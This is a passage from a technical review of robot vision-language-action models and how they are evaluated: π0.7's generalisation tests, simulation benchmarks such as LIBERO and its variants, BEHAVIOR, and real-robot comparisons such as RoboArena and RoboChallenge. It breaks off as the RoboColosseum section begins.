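Ai and colleagues admit that with such varied training data they cannot easily tell how novel an instruction is, so they wrote some deliberately unusual ones and tested them on a desk covered with objects. All three models could carry out ordinary instructions such as "pick up the spoon". When the instruction referred to the object someone would use to eat soup, or to the fruit on the largest plate, π0.7 did much better than its predecessors, and subgoal images improved its performance further. The image generator apparently interprets the description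 and turns it into a picture that π0.7 can act on. Web data helped RT-2 and π0.5 in a similar way.

In two harder tests, the researchers told the robot to do the opposite of what its training data showed. In the recordings of table clearing, rubbish always goes into the bin and dishes into a tub. The researchers told the robot to put seven dishes and utensils in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub. A robot that ignored the instruction and followed its training would score zero. In the other test, the robot had to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, although the recordings only showed food going from the fridge to the microwave.

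π0.7 did much better than the older models on both tasks. These are direct tests of the shortcut described earlier, in which a robot infers the task from the scene, and π0.7 had evidently become less dependent on it. On the microwave task, though, it needed the generated images to do well, so words alone did not always overcome the habit.

Partial credit makes the microwave score harder to interpret. Opening and closing the two doors earns four of the six points, while taking the plate out and putting it in the fridge earn one point each. A robot could in principle score 67 per cent without moving the plate.

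### Folding shirts on a robot with no folding data

Physical Intelligence also tested whether a robot could do a task that the company had recorded only on other robots. These comparisons can be roughly ranked by difficulty.

| Task | Robots in the recordings | Robot in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several kinds | Small two-armed robot | All three models did well |
| Putting a pouch in a backpack; nesting food containers | Two-armed UR5e | Small two-armed robot | π0.5 did poorly; π0.6 and π0.7 did well |
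| Putting shirts in a grocery bag | Small two-armed robot | One-armed UR5e | π0.7 was clearly ahead |
| Folding towels and T-shirts | Small two-armed robot | Two-armed UR5e | π0.7 succeeded, and did better with subgoal images |

The UR5e is an industrial arm, much longer and heavier than the arms that produced most of the company's data. It stands at the side of the table instead of at one edge and receives 20 commands a second instead of 50. Copying the small robot's movements would not work well. Human operators folding a shirt with the small robot often tilt the gripper and press the fabric against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 came down on the shirt vertically, which suits the longer arm better. In the bagging task, the small robot uses one arm to hold the bag open, whereas the single UR5e reached in from above.

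For comparison with the folding result, the researchers recruited ten of their own operators, all from the most experienced 2 per cent. They averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience and knew the small robot well, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without practising.

| | π0.7 with subgoal images | Ten expert operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80.6% |
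| Task progress | 85.6% | 90.9% |

An attempt succeeded only if it scored all six points, three for the folds and three for neatness. Every attempt began with the shirt flat on the table, which is easier than having to take it from a laundry basket first.

The two measured success rates are almost identical, but the samples are too small to establish that the true rates are this close. Even if the robot also made 30 attempts, the results would be compatible with a true difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. The operators' figure of 80.6 per cent is also impossible with 30 pass-or-fail attempts, though 25 successes in 31 attempts would produce it.

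The operators are a sensible benchmark for this question because, like the model, they had learned to fold shirts on one robot and had to adapt to another. But the UR5e is a heavy arm that Ai and colleagues describe as hard to teleoperate, so the comparison does not show that π0.7 folds as well as a person using their hands, or as well as an operator who has had a week to get used to the robot.

The result is still some of the strongest evidence so far of transfer between robots. Google's motion-transfer tests also examined such transfer, and Physical Intelligence adds a precise, two-handed task with soft material and a comparison with humans. If the result holds more widely, developers could collect demonstrations on cheap, light arms that are easy to steer and use them to train models for heavier, more expensive industrial arms that are harder to steer.

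### Coaching a robot through a new task

The most ambitious tests involved tasks for which the company had collected no demonstrations on any robot. Some were short, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker, wiping a pair of headphones or spinning a desk fan. π0.7 could do these from a plain instruction, and adding subgoal images made little difference.

Longer tasks were too much for it. When the researchers told the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts, completed part of the task and did not finish. They then coached it, giving one step at a time:

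1. Grasp the handle of the air fryer with the left hand.
2. Open it.
3. Pick up the sweet potato with the right hand.
4. Put it inside.
5. Close the air fryer.

With this coaching, π0.7 did much better at loading the air fryer, emptying it and toasting a bagel. Subgoal images raised its scores further. π0.5 and π0.6 did very poorly with the same coaching because they could not reliably follow the individual steps.

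The coach supplies the plan, and the model has to turn each step into movement with an appliance it has hardly seen. The robot failed alone but did well with coaching, which suggests that planning limited it more than movement did. The Hi Robot trials had suggested the same when a human expert replaced the planning model. But coaching can't supply a missing skill, so telling π0.7 to grip the handle would not help if it hadn't learned how.

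Ai and colleagues then replaced the live coach with a planning model, fine-tuned on the spoken steps from earlier sessions to give π0.7 each step at the right time. On five tasks, including the air fryer and the bagel, this roughly matched live coaching. Nobody had to steer the robot, so a person who knows how to use an air fryer but has never operated a robot could in principle teach it.

The autonomous version is no longer a zero-shot result for the complete system because the planner has trained on that task, though the part that produces the movements has not. The amount of help varies considerably between π0.7's headline results.

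| Result | What the robot data lacked | Help the robot received |
|---|---|---|
| Espresso, laundry and boxes | Nothing important | No fine-tuning, but training included specialists' practice |
| 14 instruction scenarios | The rooms | Three to six instructions from a person |
| Microwave to fridge | Food moving in that direction | Subgoal images, which were essential |
| Shirt folding on the UR5e | Any laundry folding on that robot | Subgoal images |
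| Short new tasks | Demonstrations of the task | A plain instruction |
| Air fryer, first attempt | Demonstrations of the task | A plain instruction; the robot did not finish |
| Air fryer, coached | Demonstrations of the task | A person's instruction for every step |
| Air fryer, autonomous | Demonstrations of the task | A planner fine-tuned on the coaching |

The tasks are also simpler than they sound. In the air fryer task, the robot earns one point each for opening the fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer, but none for switching it on. Toasting the bagel is more demanding because the robot has to turn the toaster oven's knob, fetch a plate from an overhead cupboard and serve the bagel on it. Some of these tasks take up to five minutes.

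### How new the unseen tasks were

Ai and colleagues report that success rates are often above 90 per cent on seen tasks, but between 60 and 80 per cent on unseen tasks or on familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them. The shirt-folding result is at the top of that lower range. A robot that fails this often is not ready to work unsupervised, but these rates are high for tasks without demonstrations. DreamZero succeeded in 22.5 per cent of its attempts at unseen tasks, though it was tested on a different robot and different tasks.

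The range depends on which tasks count as "unseen", and the researchers concede that they can't always tell. They know which tasks they set out to record, but a related skill may also appear in the recordings under another label or as an incidental part of another task.

The air fryer shows how this can happen. The company had collected no demonstrations of cooking with one, but after a long search Ai and colleagues found two episodes from a home in which a robot pushed the basket of an air fryer shut or moved it along the counter. They also found related recordings in the public DROID dataset, which uses a different robot arm. Human videos and datasets from elsewhere showed similar appliances too. The training data therefore included air fryers, but none of these recordings contains the whole task, and the researchers say that they look quite different from what π0.7 did in the tests.

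The company replies that this is what compositional generalisation means. A model that has learned to open drawers, pick up vegetables and push things shut can combine those skills to load an air fryer, much as a language model can combine translation with a file format it learned separately. The researchers argue that the user gets the same benefit whether the behaviour is new or a new combination of existing skills, because a prompt replaces a set of demonstrations.

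This definition is reasonable, since most people would agree that a cook who has used an oven and a drawer has learned something that applies to air fryers. The ability it describes is also useful on the tasks that worked. But a user with a different task needs to know whether π0.7 will also work on it, and that depends on how closely the task resembles something in a dataset that outsiders cannot search. The company picked the test tasks, and most were household jobs that involve familiar actions such as grasping, opening, placing and wiping. A success rate of 60 to 80 per cent on those tasks is a poor guide to how π0.7 would do at a task like threading a sewing machine.

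Researchers could measure the dependence directly by removing every recording of an air fryer, retraining the model and repeating the test. They could then remove recordings of similar appliances and see how quickly performance falls. The ablation that removed the most varied 20 per cent of the data was a less targeted version of this experiment, and it substantially reduced performance.

This problem affects shirt folding on the UR5e less, because it is much easier to check whether a particular robot has ever folded laundry than whether a skill resembling air-fryer use appears in the training data under another name. The claim is also narrower, since π0.7 was trained on many folding demonstrations from other robots. The best-supported result is therefore that π0.7 can transfer a known skill to a new robot. The evidence that it can perform entirely new tasks is promising but harder to interpret.

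### The model behind the October 2026 API

On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets other companies fine-tune its models and run them over the internet. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) promises access to the "latest models" and reports that the newest one available needs less fine-tuning data and is more capable, but it does not name that model or give test results for it. At the end of October, π0.7 was still the newest model named on the company's website, so the service may run π0.7 or an unannounced successor.

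The service is built for fine-tuning. Developers upload demonstrations from their own robots, train a model on them, test it, and use its failures to decide what to record next. Physical Intelligence reports that one early customer, Almond, repeated this cycle for four days before its two-armed robot could remove the rough edges from spacers used in its own assembly. Six months after π0.7 matched the company's specialist models without fine-tuning, customers still use the service to train new specialists.

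## Tests in simulation that change the scene or the instruction

When Google or Physical Intelligence tests a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, nobody else can repeat the test, and outsiders cannot check how unfamiliar the task was. Simulators solve part of this problem because researchers can restore a scene exactly, change only the camera angle and repeat the task with any model whose weights are public. Simulation also saves time. One of the benchmarks below has 10,030 test scenes. If a real attempt took two minutes, including the reset, one robot would need about 334 hours to try each scene once.

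Most of these tests build on LIBERO, the benchmark also used to compare output methods. It has 40 tasks for a simulated arm, divided into four suites. In the Spatial suite, the arm must identify an object by its position, such as the bowl next to the cookie box. In the Object suite, it must put a named item in a basket. The ten tasks in the Goal suite share a single scene, and the tasks in the Long suite have more steps. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations for training and 50 fixed starting scenes for testing, so a full test takes 2,000 attempts.

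Current models succeed in almost every attempt on this benchmark. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports a success rate of 99.0 per cent and *NF-VLA* (2026) reports 98.4. The difference is about 12 attempts in 2,000, which could be due to chance.

These scores show little about generalisation, because the test scenes are nearly the same as the training scenes. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that in six of the ten Object tasks, the target is in the same place in all 50 starting scenes, and in the other four its position varies by at most 1.9 cm. Every starting position lies within 5 mm of one in the demonstrations, so a robot could do very well by repeating a memorised movement.

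### Changing the camera, the light and the arm's starting pose

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered LIBERO in seven ways to make those 10,030 scenes. They moved or tilted the fixed camera, started the arm in a different pose, changed the lighting and textures, blurred the images, added or moved objects, and reworded the instructions. They tested ten open models. In the table below, OpenVLA-OFT is Kim and colleagues' regression model, trained on all four suites at once. The third column shows the same design after further training on more than 20,000 simulated episodes with varied scenes.

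| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, varied training | MachEmbodied-U0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 13.8% | 55.6% | 92.8% | 70.2% |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0% | 21.7% | 30.3% | 75.7% |
| Wording | 58.8% | 81.0% | 85.8% | 90.4% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 92.7% | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| Background | 81.4% | 91.0% | 93.9% | 81.9% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 78.6% | 89.3% | 81.3% |
| Object layout | 68.9% | 68.7% | 77.6% | 84.5% |
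| All changes | 53.6% | 67.9% | 79.5% | 82.5% |

On unaltered LIBERO, π0 scored 94.2 per cent and this version of OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.6. New lighting or a new background lowered their scores relatively little. A new camera position or starting pose lowered them far more, because it changes the relation between the model's input and the command it must output. A second camera on the wrist helps because it moves with the gripper and the benchmark does not alter it. Without a wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 10.4 per cent of the scenes with a changed camera position.

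Varied training, which included views from moved cameras, almost solved the camera problem but hardly helped with changes to the starting pose. The camera result shows a practical remedy for changes a developer can foresee, but it is weak evidence that the model will cope with unforeseen ones.

The highest total score on LIBERO-Plus from 2026 is 87.8 per cent, reported in *ΔWAM* for a world action model whose training gives more weight to the errors that matter for movement. The best of Fei and colleagues' original ten models lost 27.5 percentage points between LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, while ΔWAM lost 10.4, about three fifths less. ΔWAM scored 96.2 per cent with new starting poses but 60.9 per cent with new camera positions.

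Other developers have closed the gap in different ways. *StellaVLA* (2026) reaches 85.1 per cent by giving the model a structured demonstration of the task as part of its input. The demonstration added 23.5 points over a similar model when the camera moved, but only 0.1 when the objects moved, because the positions in the demonstration were then wrong. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) expresses commands relative to a local frame instead of fixed axes in the room, so that the same intended movement produces more similar numbers from different viewpoints. This helped most when the camera or starting pose changed.

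However, much of the improvement may not have needed a new method. Fei and colleagues did not test π0.5, which dates from April 2025. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that it scored 84.6 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, and it scored 85.7 in ΔWAM's comparison. Both scores are over 30 points higher than π0's, and the best result since then is only two or three points higher still. π0.5's broad training on web data and many robots is a plausible reason, though no controlled experiment isolates its effect here. Small differences between papers are also unreliable. *REKI* (2026) points out that two models' published totals do not match their own scores for the seven changes.

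### Moving the target

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests models with changes that make a memorised movement fail. It alters the appearance of objects and the wording of the instruction, and it also swaps the positions of objects and sets different tasks in familiar scenes. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero on the last two changes, which were harder. π0.5 averaged about 21 per cent with swapped positions and less than 1 per cent on new tasks. When the researchers removed the target object, the arm still reached for the place where it usually was and closed the empty gripper.

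A zero can also mean that the new arrangement is very hard or impossible, for example because another object blocks the way. To guard against this, Ide and colleagues moved the target by 4 to 12 cm and kept only the arrangements in which a separate reference model succeeded at least 75 per cent of the time. π0.5 scored 89.5 per cent on these arrangements and X-VLA, another open model, scored 22.1 per cent, although both had scored about 98 per cent on the standard scenes. π0.5 can evidently find a target that has moved. LIBERO-PRO's swaps are probably harder for it because they may put a different object where the target used to be.

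Even that result depends on how many commands the robot carries out before the model receives new images, a setting that often gets little attention in papers. This test used ten. With π0.5's public default of 50, its score was 85.7 per cent on the standard scenes and 40.2 per cent on the moved targets.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at finding a moved target without lowering its usual score. Ide and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 200 scripted demonstrations of one task. It still succeeded every time from the standard positions, but its success rate with moved targets fell from 93.3 to 34.7 per cent. Fine-tuning on LIBERO's own human demonstrations did less harm, with an average loss of 6.6 points across the ten Object tasks. Developers who adapt a model to one workplace would therefore benefit from testing it slightly outside the positions they recorded.

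*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds changes that happen while the robot is working, such as an object that moves or a camera that fails. It tested 17 policies on eight tasks. The best average success rates were 71.2 per cent for changes made before the attempt and 81.8 per cent for changes made during it. They came from two models that scored 97 to 99 per cent without changes. The averages combine changes of very different difficulty. π0.5 succeeded 93.3 per cent of the time with a rephrased instruction but 0.8 per cent under one disruption to how commands are carried out.

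### Blank, nonsensical and reworded instructions

A robot that succeeds at "pick up the alphabet soup" may not have used the words. Fei and colleagues tested this by giving OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on the Object suite but dropped considerably on the Long suite. When they asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the training task was to fetch the soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the soup. Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with strings such as "xxx", and the arm made nearly the same movement as before.

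Ide and colleagues found that both teams overgeneralised when they concluded from such results that these models largely ignore language. The models do use the instruction when the scene allows several tasks and all of those tasks were in the training data. In the Goal suite, where one scene serves ten tasks, Ide and colleagues replaced the instruction in each attempt with one for another task. Every model they tested completed the requested task in at least 75.8 per cent of attempts, and none completed the original task.

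Telling ten instructions apart takes only modest understanding, because a model could treat each one as a label. The LIBERO-Para benchmark tests for this by rewording the Goal suite's instructions in 4,092 attempts. According to 机器之心's *反击VLA中「L」无用论* (2026), SmolVLA's success rate fell from 72.0 to 4.5 per cent, and that of VLA-Adapter, another small model, fell from 98.2 to 46.8 per cent. π0.5 succeeded on 73.6 per cent of the reworded commands. Rewording lowered most models' scores less in LIBERO-Plus, perhaps because many of its scenes show what the task is.

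The same team looked for where the meaning gets lost. It ran VLA-Adapter on a reworded instruction but replaced the language features in one late layer with those from the original wording. In paired trials, success rose from 60 to 96 per cent. The action network was therefore reacting to differences in phrasing that do not affect the task. To fix this, the researchers encoded the instruction with a separate text model that receives no images, then retrained the action network from scratch. Without any reworded training examples, VLA-Adapter reached 70.9 per cent, SmolVLA 49.1 and π0.5 75.6.

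Irrelevant text in the instructions distorted some models' scores on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark. The benchmark's software added its own settings to 84.7 per cent of the instructions, so a model might receive a request for soup followed by "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". When Ide and colleagues removed this text, the score of a SmolVLA trained on LIBERO-Plus data rose from 7.3 to 59.0 per cent on the altered Object tasks, while the scores of the eight models outside the SmolVLA family changed by at most 8.2 points. The large losses that Fei and colleagues reported for other models are therefore mostly real, but any ranking that includes SmolVLA is suspect.

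### Why the scene can replace the sentence

LIBERO uses 20 commands a second, so a 15-second demonstration supplies 300 pairs of images and actions but only one sentence of instruction. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes poor instruction following to this imbalance. Training does little to make the network use the words if it can infer the task from the scene, as in the earlier example of the green table.

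Information theory puts a limit on what the instruction can contribute:

I(action; instruction | image) ≤ H(instruction | image).

The left side is how much the instruction helps to predict the action once the image is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is given the image. If a scene always goes with one task, that uncertainty is zero, so the instruction cannot help. If ten tasks are equally common in the same scene, the uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. This matches the tests above, in which a blank instruction did little harm in the Object suite but models followed a switched instruction in the Goal suite. It also suggests that the problem is scenes that predict the instruction, rather than the ratio of 300 to one itself. π0.7's reversed tasks tested for this problem on real robots.

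Collecting several tasks in every scene is the direct remedy, but it is expensive. Xu and colleagues instead change the order of training. Their method, APT, starts from Bayes' rule:

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ π(a | v) × p(ℓ | v, a).

Here v is the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The first factor measures how likely a movement is in the scene, and the second measures how well the instruction fits that movement. Suppose the arm reaches for a cup in 80 per cent of the demonstrations at a table and for a spoon in the other 20 per cent. If the instruction "pick up the spoon" has a probability of 0.9 when the arm is reaching for the spoon and 0.02 when it is reaching for the cup, the policy should choose the spoon (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.02), or about 92 per cent, of the time.

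APT trains for the two factors in turn, although it never calculates the second one separately:

1. The action expert learns from images and actions alone. The VLM backbone stays frozen, and the expert receives no language.
2. The researchers insert a new layer after each of the expert's existing layers, let the instruction in and train the expert further on all the data. In the best version, the backbone trains too.

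By the second stage, the expert already produces sensible movements, so it should send fewer damaging gradients into the backbone. Physical Intelligence's knowledge insulation prevents this damage by blocking those gradients.

In the cleanest test, a simulated pick-and-place task, Xu and colleagues trained the same design with and without the first stage. When they also trained the backbone, the first stage raised success from 56 to 84 per cent with unseen objects and from 66 to 92 per cent with unseen containers. When they skipped the first stage and blocked gradients to the backbone, success was 58 per cent with unseen objects and 40 per cent with unseen containers. On LIBERO-PRO's swapped positions and new tasks together, APT averaged 27 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for π0.5. New tasks accounted for about four fifths of the difference.

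| Model | LIBERO-PRO, positions swapped | LIBERO-PRO, new task in a familiar scene |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| APT | 27% | 28% |
| Reasoning model trained by practice in simulation | 58% | 57% |

A high score on the Spatial suite also raises APT's average on new tasks. APT scored 62 per cent on that suite and between 12 and 20 per cent on the other three. NEO-VLA scored below 7 per cent on both kinds of change, despite being co-trained on web data.

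The last row shows the 27-billion-parameter model from *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*. It writes out its reasoning before each movement and learned by reinforcement learning, with no demonstrations to imitate. On unaltered LIBERO it scored 74.4 per cent, well below π0.5's 96.9, but it lost only 17 points when the task changed. Training by reward does not in itself rule out the shortcut, because the model could still have learned to infer the task from the practice scenes. The researchers suggest that the model kept its original ability to interpret instructions and learned to act on its reasoning. It is slow, taking about 4.3 seconds of computing per movement on a top data-centre chip, and with much less reasoning its LIBERO score fell to 21.9 per cent.

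### A hundred household chores

LIBERO tests short tasks at a table, while the BEHAVIOR Challenge tests full household chores, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, using a simulated robot with wheels and two arms. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes the 2026 rules. The challenge has 100 chores with 200 demonstrations each, about 1,950 hours in total, and the robot gets one and a half times as long as the average demonstration took. The robot's score, Q, is the share of the goal's conditions that it meets. If the goal were four plates in a cupboard and the door shut, a robot that put away three plates and left the door open would score 0.6.

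The North Star won in November 2026 with a score of 0.683 and completed 48.2 per cent of its attempts in full, according to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), the runner-up's report. The 2025 winner, Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge*, scored about 0.26. The two averages are not directly comparable because the 2025 contest had 50 of the same chores and a looser time limit, but a rise this large is hard to explain by the choice of chores alone.

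Part of the rise comes from what developers build around the model. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that a single model scored 0.460 on the public test scenes, several models together scored 0.604, and a complete agent system scored 0.641. An entry under that system's name scored 0.498 on the hidden scenes that decided the contest.

The runner-up's results also show how inconsistent these robots are. It officially scored 0.615 and completed 41.2 per cent of attempts. Picking the best of several attempts at each scene, which the rules forbid, would have raised those figures to 0.891 and 79.5 per cent, so the robot could do most of the chores some of the time. All the chores had demonstrations, so the contest measures how well a policy completes long, familiar tasks, not whether it can do new ones.

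### How well simulated scores predict real ones

A simulator with inaccurate success rates can still help researchers choose between models if it ranks them correctly. SIMPLER (also called SimplerEnv) recreates test scenes for two real robots so that researchers can compare simulated and real rankings. A common measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of models that both tests put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means identical rankings. Ide and colleagues found that moving the targets exposed more weaknesses than the standard scenes did but gave the same τ, so the harder test was no better at predicting the real ranking.

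Settings can also change the outcome of such comparisons. In SimplerEnv, X-VLA's success rate with one of the robots rose from 0 to 94 per cent when the robot carried out 30 commands at a time instead of five.

The three versions of the reasoning model allow a small direct comparison between simulation and real trials. On two tasks in simulation, with results weighted to match the real trials, they scored 11, 32 and 74 per cent. In the real trials described earlier, which used a different robot, they scored 0, 23 and 60 per cent. The order is the same, and each real score is lower. However, three versions would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, and these differed so much that a crude simulator could have ranked them.

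Rankings are less certain when scores are close. On RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark, π0.5 scored 28.0 per cent and the video-based DreamZero scored 25.7 per cent. In NVIDIA's trials with a real Franka arm, DreamZero did better than the VLAs. Both gaps are small and the tasks differed, so neither result disproves the other.

Success rates in simulation are a poor guide to success rates on real robots. π0.5 scored below 1 per cent on LIBERO-PRO's new tasks, but in Xu and colleagues' real pick-and-place trials it succeeded in 36 of 80 attempts with unseen objects, some of which were also in unseen surroundings. APT succeeded in 61 of 80. The simulated tests ranked the two models correctly, but π0.5's LIBERO-PRO score greatly underestimated its success rate on this robot.

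Simulation is least reliable for tasks that require fine dexterity. He and Xu explain that contact forces change very quickly and depend on fine surface texture, which the usual robot description files omit. A simulated plug may slide into a socket where a real one would catch on the rim. Motors and cameras also respond with delays and errors that a simulator only approximates. Cloth is even harder to simulate, because a shirt can bend almost anywhere and rubs against itself as well as the gripper. LIBERO mostly avoids the problem by using rigid objects, and BEHAVIOR provides colour images, depth and joint positions but no touch sensing. High scores on either benchmark are therefore poor evidence that a robot can fold a shirt or tighten a bottle cap.

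## Blind and independent comparisons on real robots

Somebody has to reset the scene after every attempt by a real robot, so many published comparisons rest on ten or twenty attempts per model. Suppose one model succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts and another in 12. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result, runs from 58 to 92 per cent for the first model and from 39 to 78 per cent for the second. A simple test divides the gap by the scatter that chance would produce if both models had the pooled success rate of 70 per cent:

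z = (0.8 − 0.6) / √(0.7 × 0.3 × (1/20 + 1/20)) ≈ 1.38.

Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 17 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.17). Researchers usually want a figure below 5 per cent before they call a difference real.

Even if the true rates were 80 and 60 per cent, twenty attempts per model would meet that standard little more than a quarter of the time. A laboratory needs about 82 attempts per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, and about 330 for a difference of 10 points, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. *AnyRank* (2026), which proposes a way to rank policies while trials are still coming in, includes an example in which twenty real-robot evaluations of each of seven policies were enough to identify the weakest but were a poor guide to the order of the other six.

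### Toyota's blinded trials

More attempts don't remove bias if the person resetting the scene favours one of the models. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM Team, 2025) addressed both this bias and the problem of too few attempts in 1,800 real-robot trials. It compared policies trained on a single task with "large behaviour models" (LBMs), which first learn from about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, drawn from public datasets and the team's own data on more than 500 tasks.

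Each policy made 50 attempts at each task in each condition. For every starting scene, the evaluators ran all the policies in random order without knowing which was which. They put the objects back by matching the live camera picture to a reference image. Other reviewers later rechecked about 27 per cent of the recorded attempts and disagreed about success in 2.3 per cent of those.

LBMs fine-tuned on a task did better overall than policies trained only on that task, both on tasks from the pretraining data and on new ones. On individual tasks, the results were often too close to show which was better. On five difficult new tasks, such as slicing an apple and fitting a bicycle rotor, the LBM had a significantly higher success rate on two and made significantly more progress on four. In setting a breakfast table, the single-task policy trained on all the demonstrations never finished the job,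 while an LBM fine-tuned on 15 per cent of them made significantly more progress.

Pretraining also helped more when conditions changed. On 16 familiar tasks in simulation, the fine-tuned LBM was significantly better on three under normal conditions and on ten after the team altered the scenes.

Without fine-tuning, the LBM did significantly worse than the single-task policy in three of eight comparisons on real robots and significantly better in none. A data-processing error that the team found afterwards may have lowered its performance. The trials therefore support multitask pretraining as a starting point for specialist policies, but not as a way to produce a ready-to-use general model.

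LBMs do not start from a VLM, so they are VLAs only in the broader sense. The benefit of varied robot data probably carries over to VLAs that do, since they train on similar recordings, but the trials don't show whether training on web images helps. The test procedure would work for any policy. However, with 50 attempts per policy and success rates near 50 per cent, a simple test reliably detects only gaps of about 28 points or more. The team's statistics also cover only one trained copy of each policy, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

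### RoboArena

Toyota's evaluators were blind but not independent, because the team had built all the policies it compared. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, spread the work across seven universities, each with a Franka arm set up as in the DROID dataset. A comparison has four steps:

1. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies and receives only their network addresses.
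2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction for it.
3. Both policies attempt the task, one after the other, from as nearly the same starting position as possible.
4. The evaluator gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice.

Since every pair may face a different task, average scores would depend on who drew the easy ones. The usual remedy, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each policy a strength θ and assumes

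P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(θB − θA)).

A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded preferences most likely. Atreya and colleagues also estimate the difficulty of the task from the same preferences. If A has a 60 per cent chance of success at a task and B has a 30 per cent chance, A alone succeeds in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 per cent of comparisons and B alone in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 per cent. On a much harder task, where their chances are 3 and 1 per cent, A alone succeeds in only about 3 per cent of comparisons, so each comparison provides little information about either.

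The original study collected 612 pairwise comparisons of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The pairwise ranking was closer to this full ranking than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough to approximate the full ranking well. RoboArena had an advantage because the full ranking used the same tasks as the pairwise comparisons and included the same attempts.

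π0-FAST came out strongest. Policies that output compressed tokens did better than those that used flow matching, and simple bins did worse than more expressive ways of representing movement. Pertsch led the development of FAST as well as co-leading RoboArena, but the evaluators did not know which policies they were scoring. The result therefore adds independent support to the earlier finding that π0-FAST follows instructions better than π0 on this robot.

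World action models and newer VLAs have since taken the top places. In early June 2026, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*, the leading scores were 1,924 for Spirit v1.6 from the Chinese company Spirit AI, 1,881 for NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy and 1,763 for NVIDIA's DreamZero. On the usual Elo scale, Spirit's 43-point lead over Cosmos3 means it would win about 56 per cent of their comparisons, and its 161-point lead over DreamZero means it would win about 72 per cent.

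Spirit's narrow lead was also uncertain. RoboArena flagged Spirit's model for having few comparisons, according to the blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* The post also reports that some volunteer evaluation teams often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. This slows the ranking down, and biases it if teams tend to abandon comparisons that are going badly for a model they favour. Blinding is less effective when evaluators can recognise a policy by the way it moves.

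### RoboChallenge

A model's position in RoboArena shows how it compares with others, but not how often it would complete a given job. RoboChallenge, the remote testing service, uses fixed tasks instead. Its first benchmark, Table30, has 30 tasks, from stacking bowls to plugging in a network cable, spread across four types of robot. A model makes ten attempts at each task, or 300 in all. To stop testers from favouring easy positions, Yakefu and colleagues require testers to move the objects until the live image matches a frame from a demonstration kept out of the training data. The testers can still know which model is running. The paper describes a blind version of the test, but the service did not offer it at launch.

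Teams can train a separate copy of a model for each task or one shared copy for all the tasks on a type of robot. The first results date from October 2025. DM0's result, from February 2026, comes from *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*, a page on the benchmark aggregator Wizwand. The page's π0 and π0.5 figures match those for shared copies.

| Model | A copy for each task | A shared copy |
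|---|---|---|
| DM0 | not listed | 37% |
| π0.5 | 43% | 18% |
| π0 | 28% | 9% |
| CogACT | 12% | not tested |

With 300 attempts per model, the 15-point lead of π0.5 over π0 is far too large to be chance, but the ten attempts at each task are too few to compare them on that task alone. On average across models, 42 per cent of attempts succeeded at simple picking and placing, 8 per cent with soft materials, and 5 per cent on tasks where the same image could appear at different stages. None of these models kept any earlier frames, so they had no way to tell the stages apart.

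DM0's shared copy succeeded about twice as often as π0.5's, although DM0 has 2 billion parameters and π0.5 has 3 billion. It is hard to judge how much of this difference comes from the model itself, because college volunteers fine-tuned the shared copy of π0.5, using about 50 demonstrations per task, and a more experienced team might have got better results. Entrants also run their models on their own computers, so Yakefu and colleagues can't check whether a supposedly shared copy is actually several specialist models, or even a person steering the robot.

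### RoboColosseum

The largest independent test so far ran from 17 September to 28 October 2026. For *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) hired full-time operators to test five VLAs and three general AI models at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. The robots were a cheap SO-101 arm, a Franka, a pair of YAM arms and a Unitree G1 humanoid.

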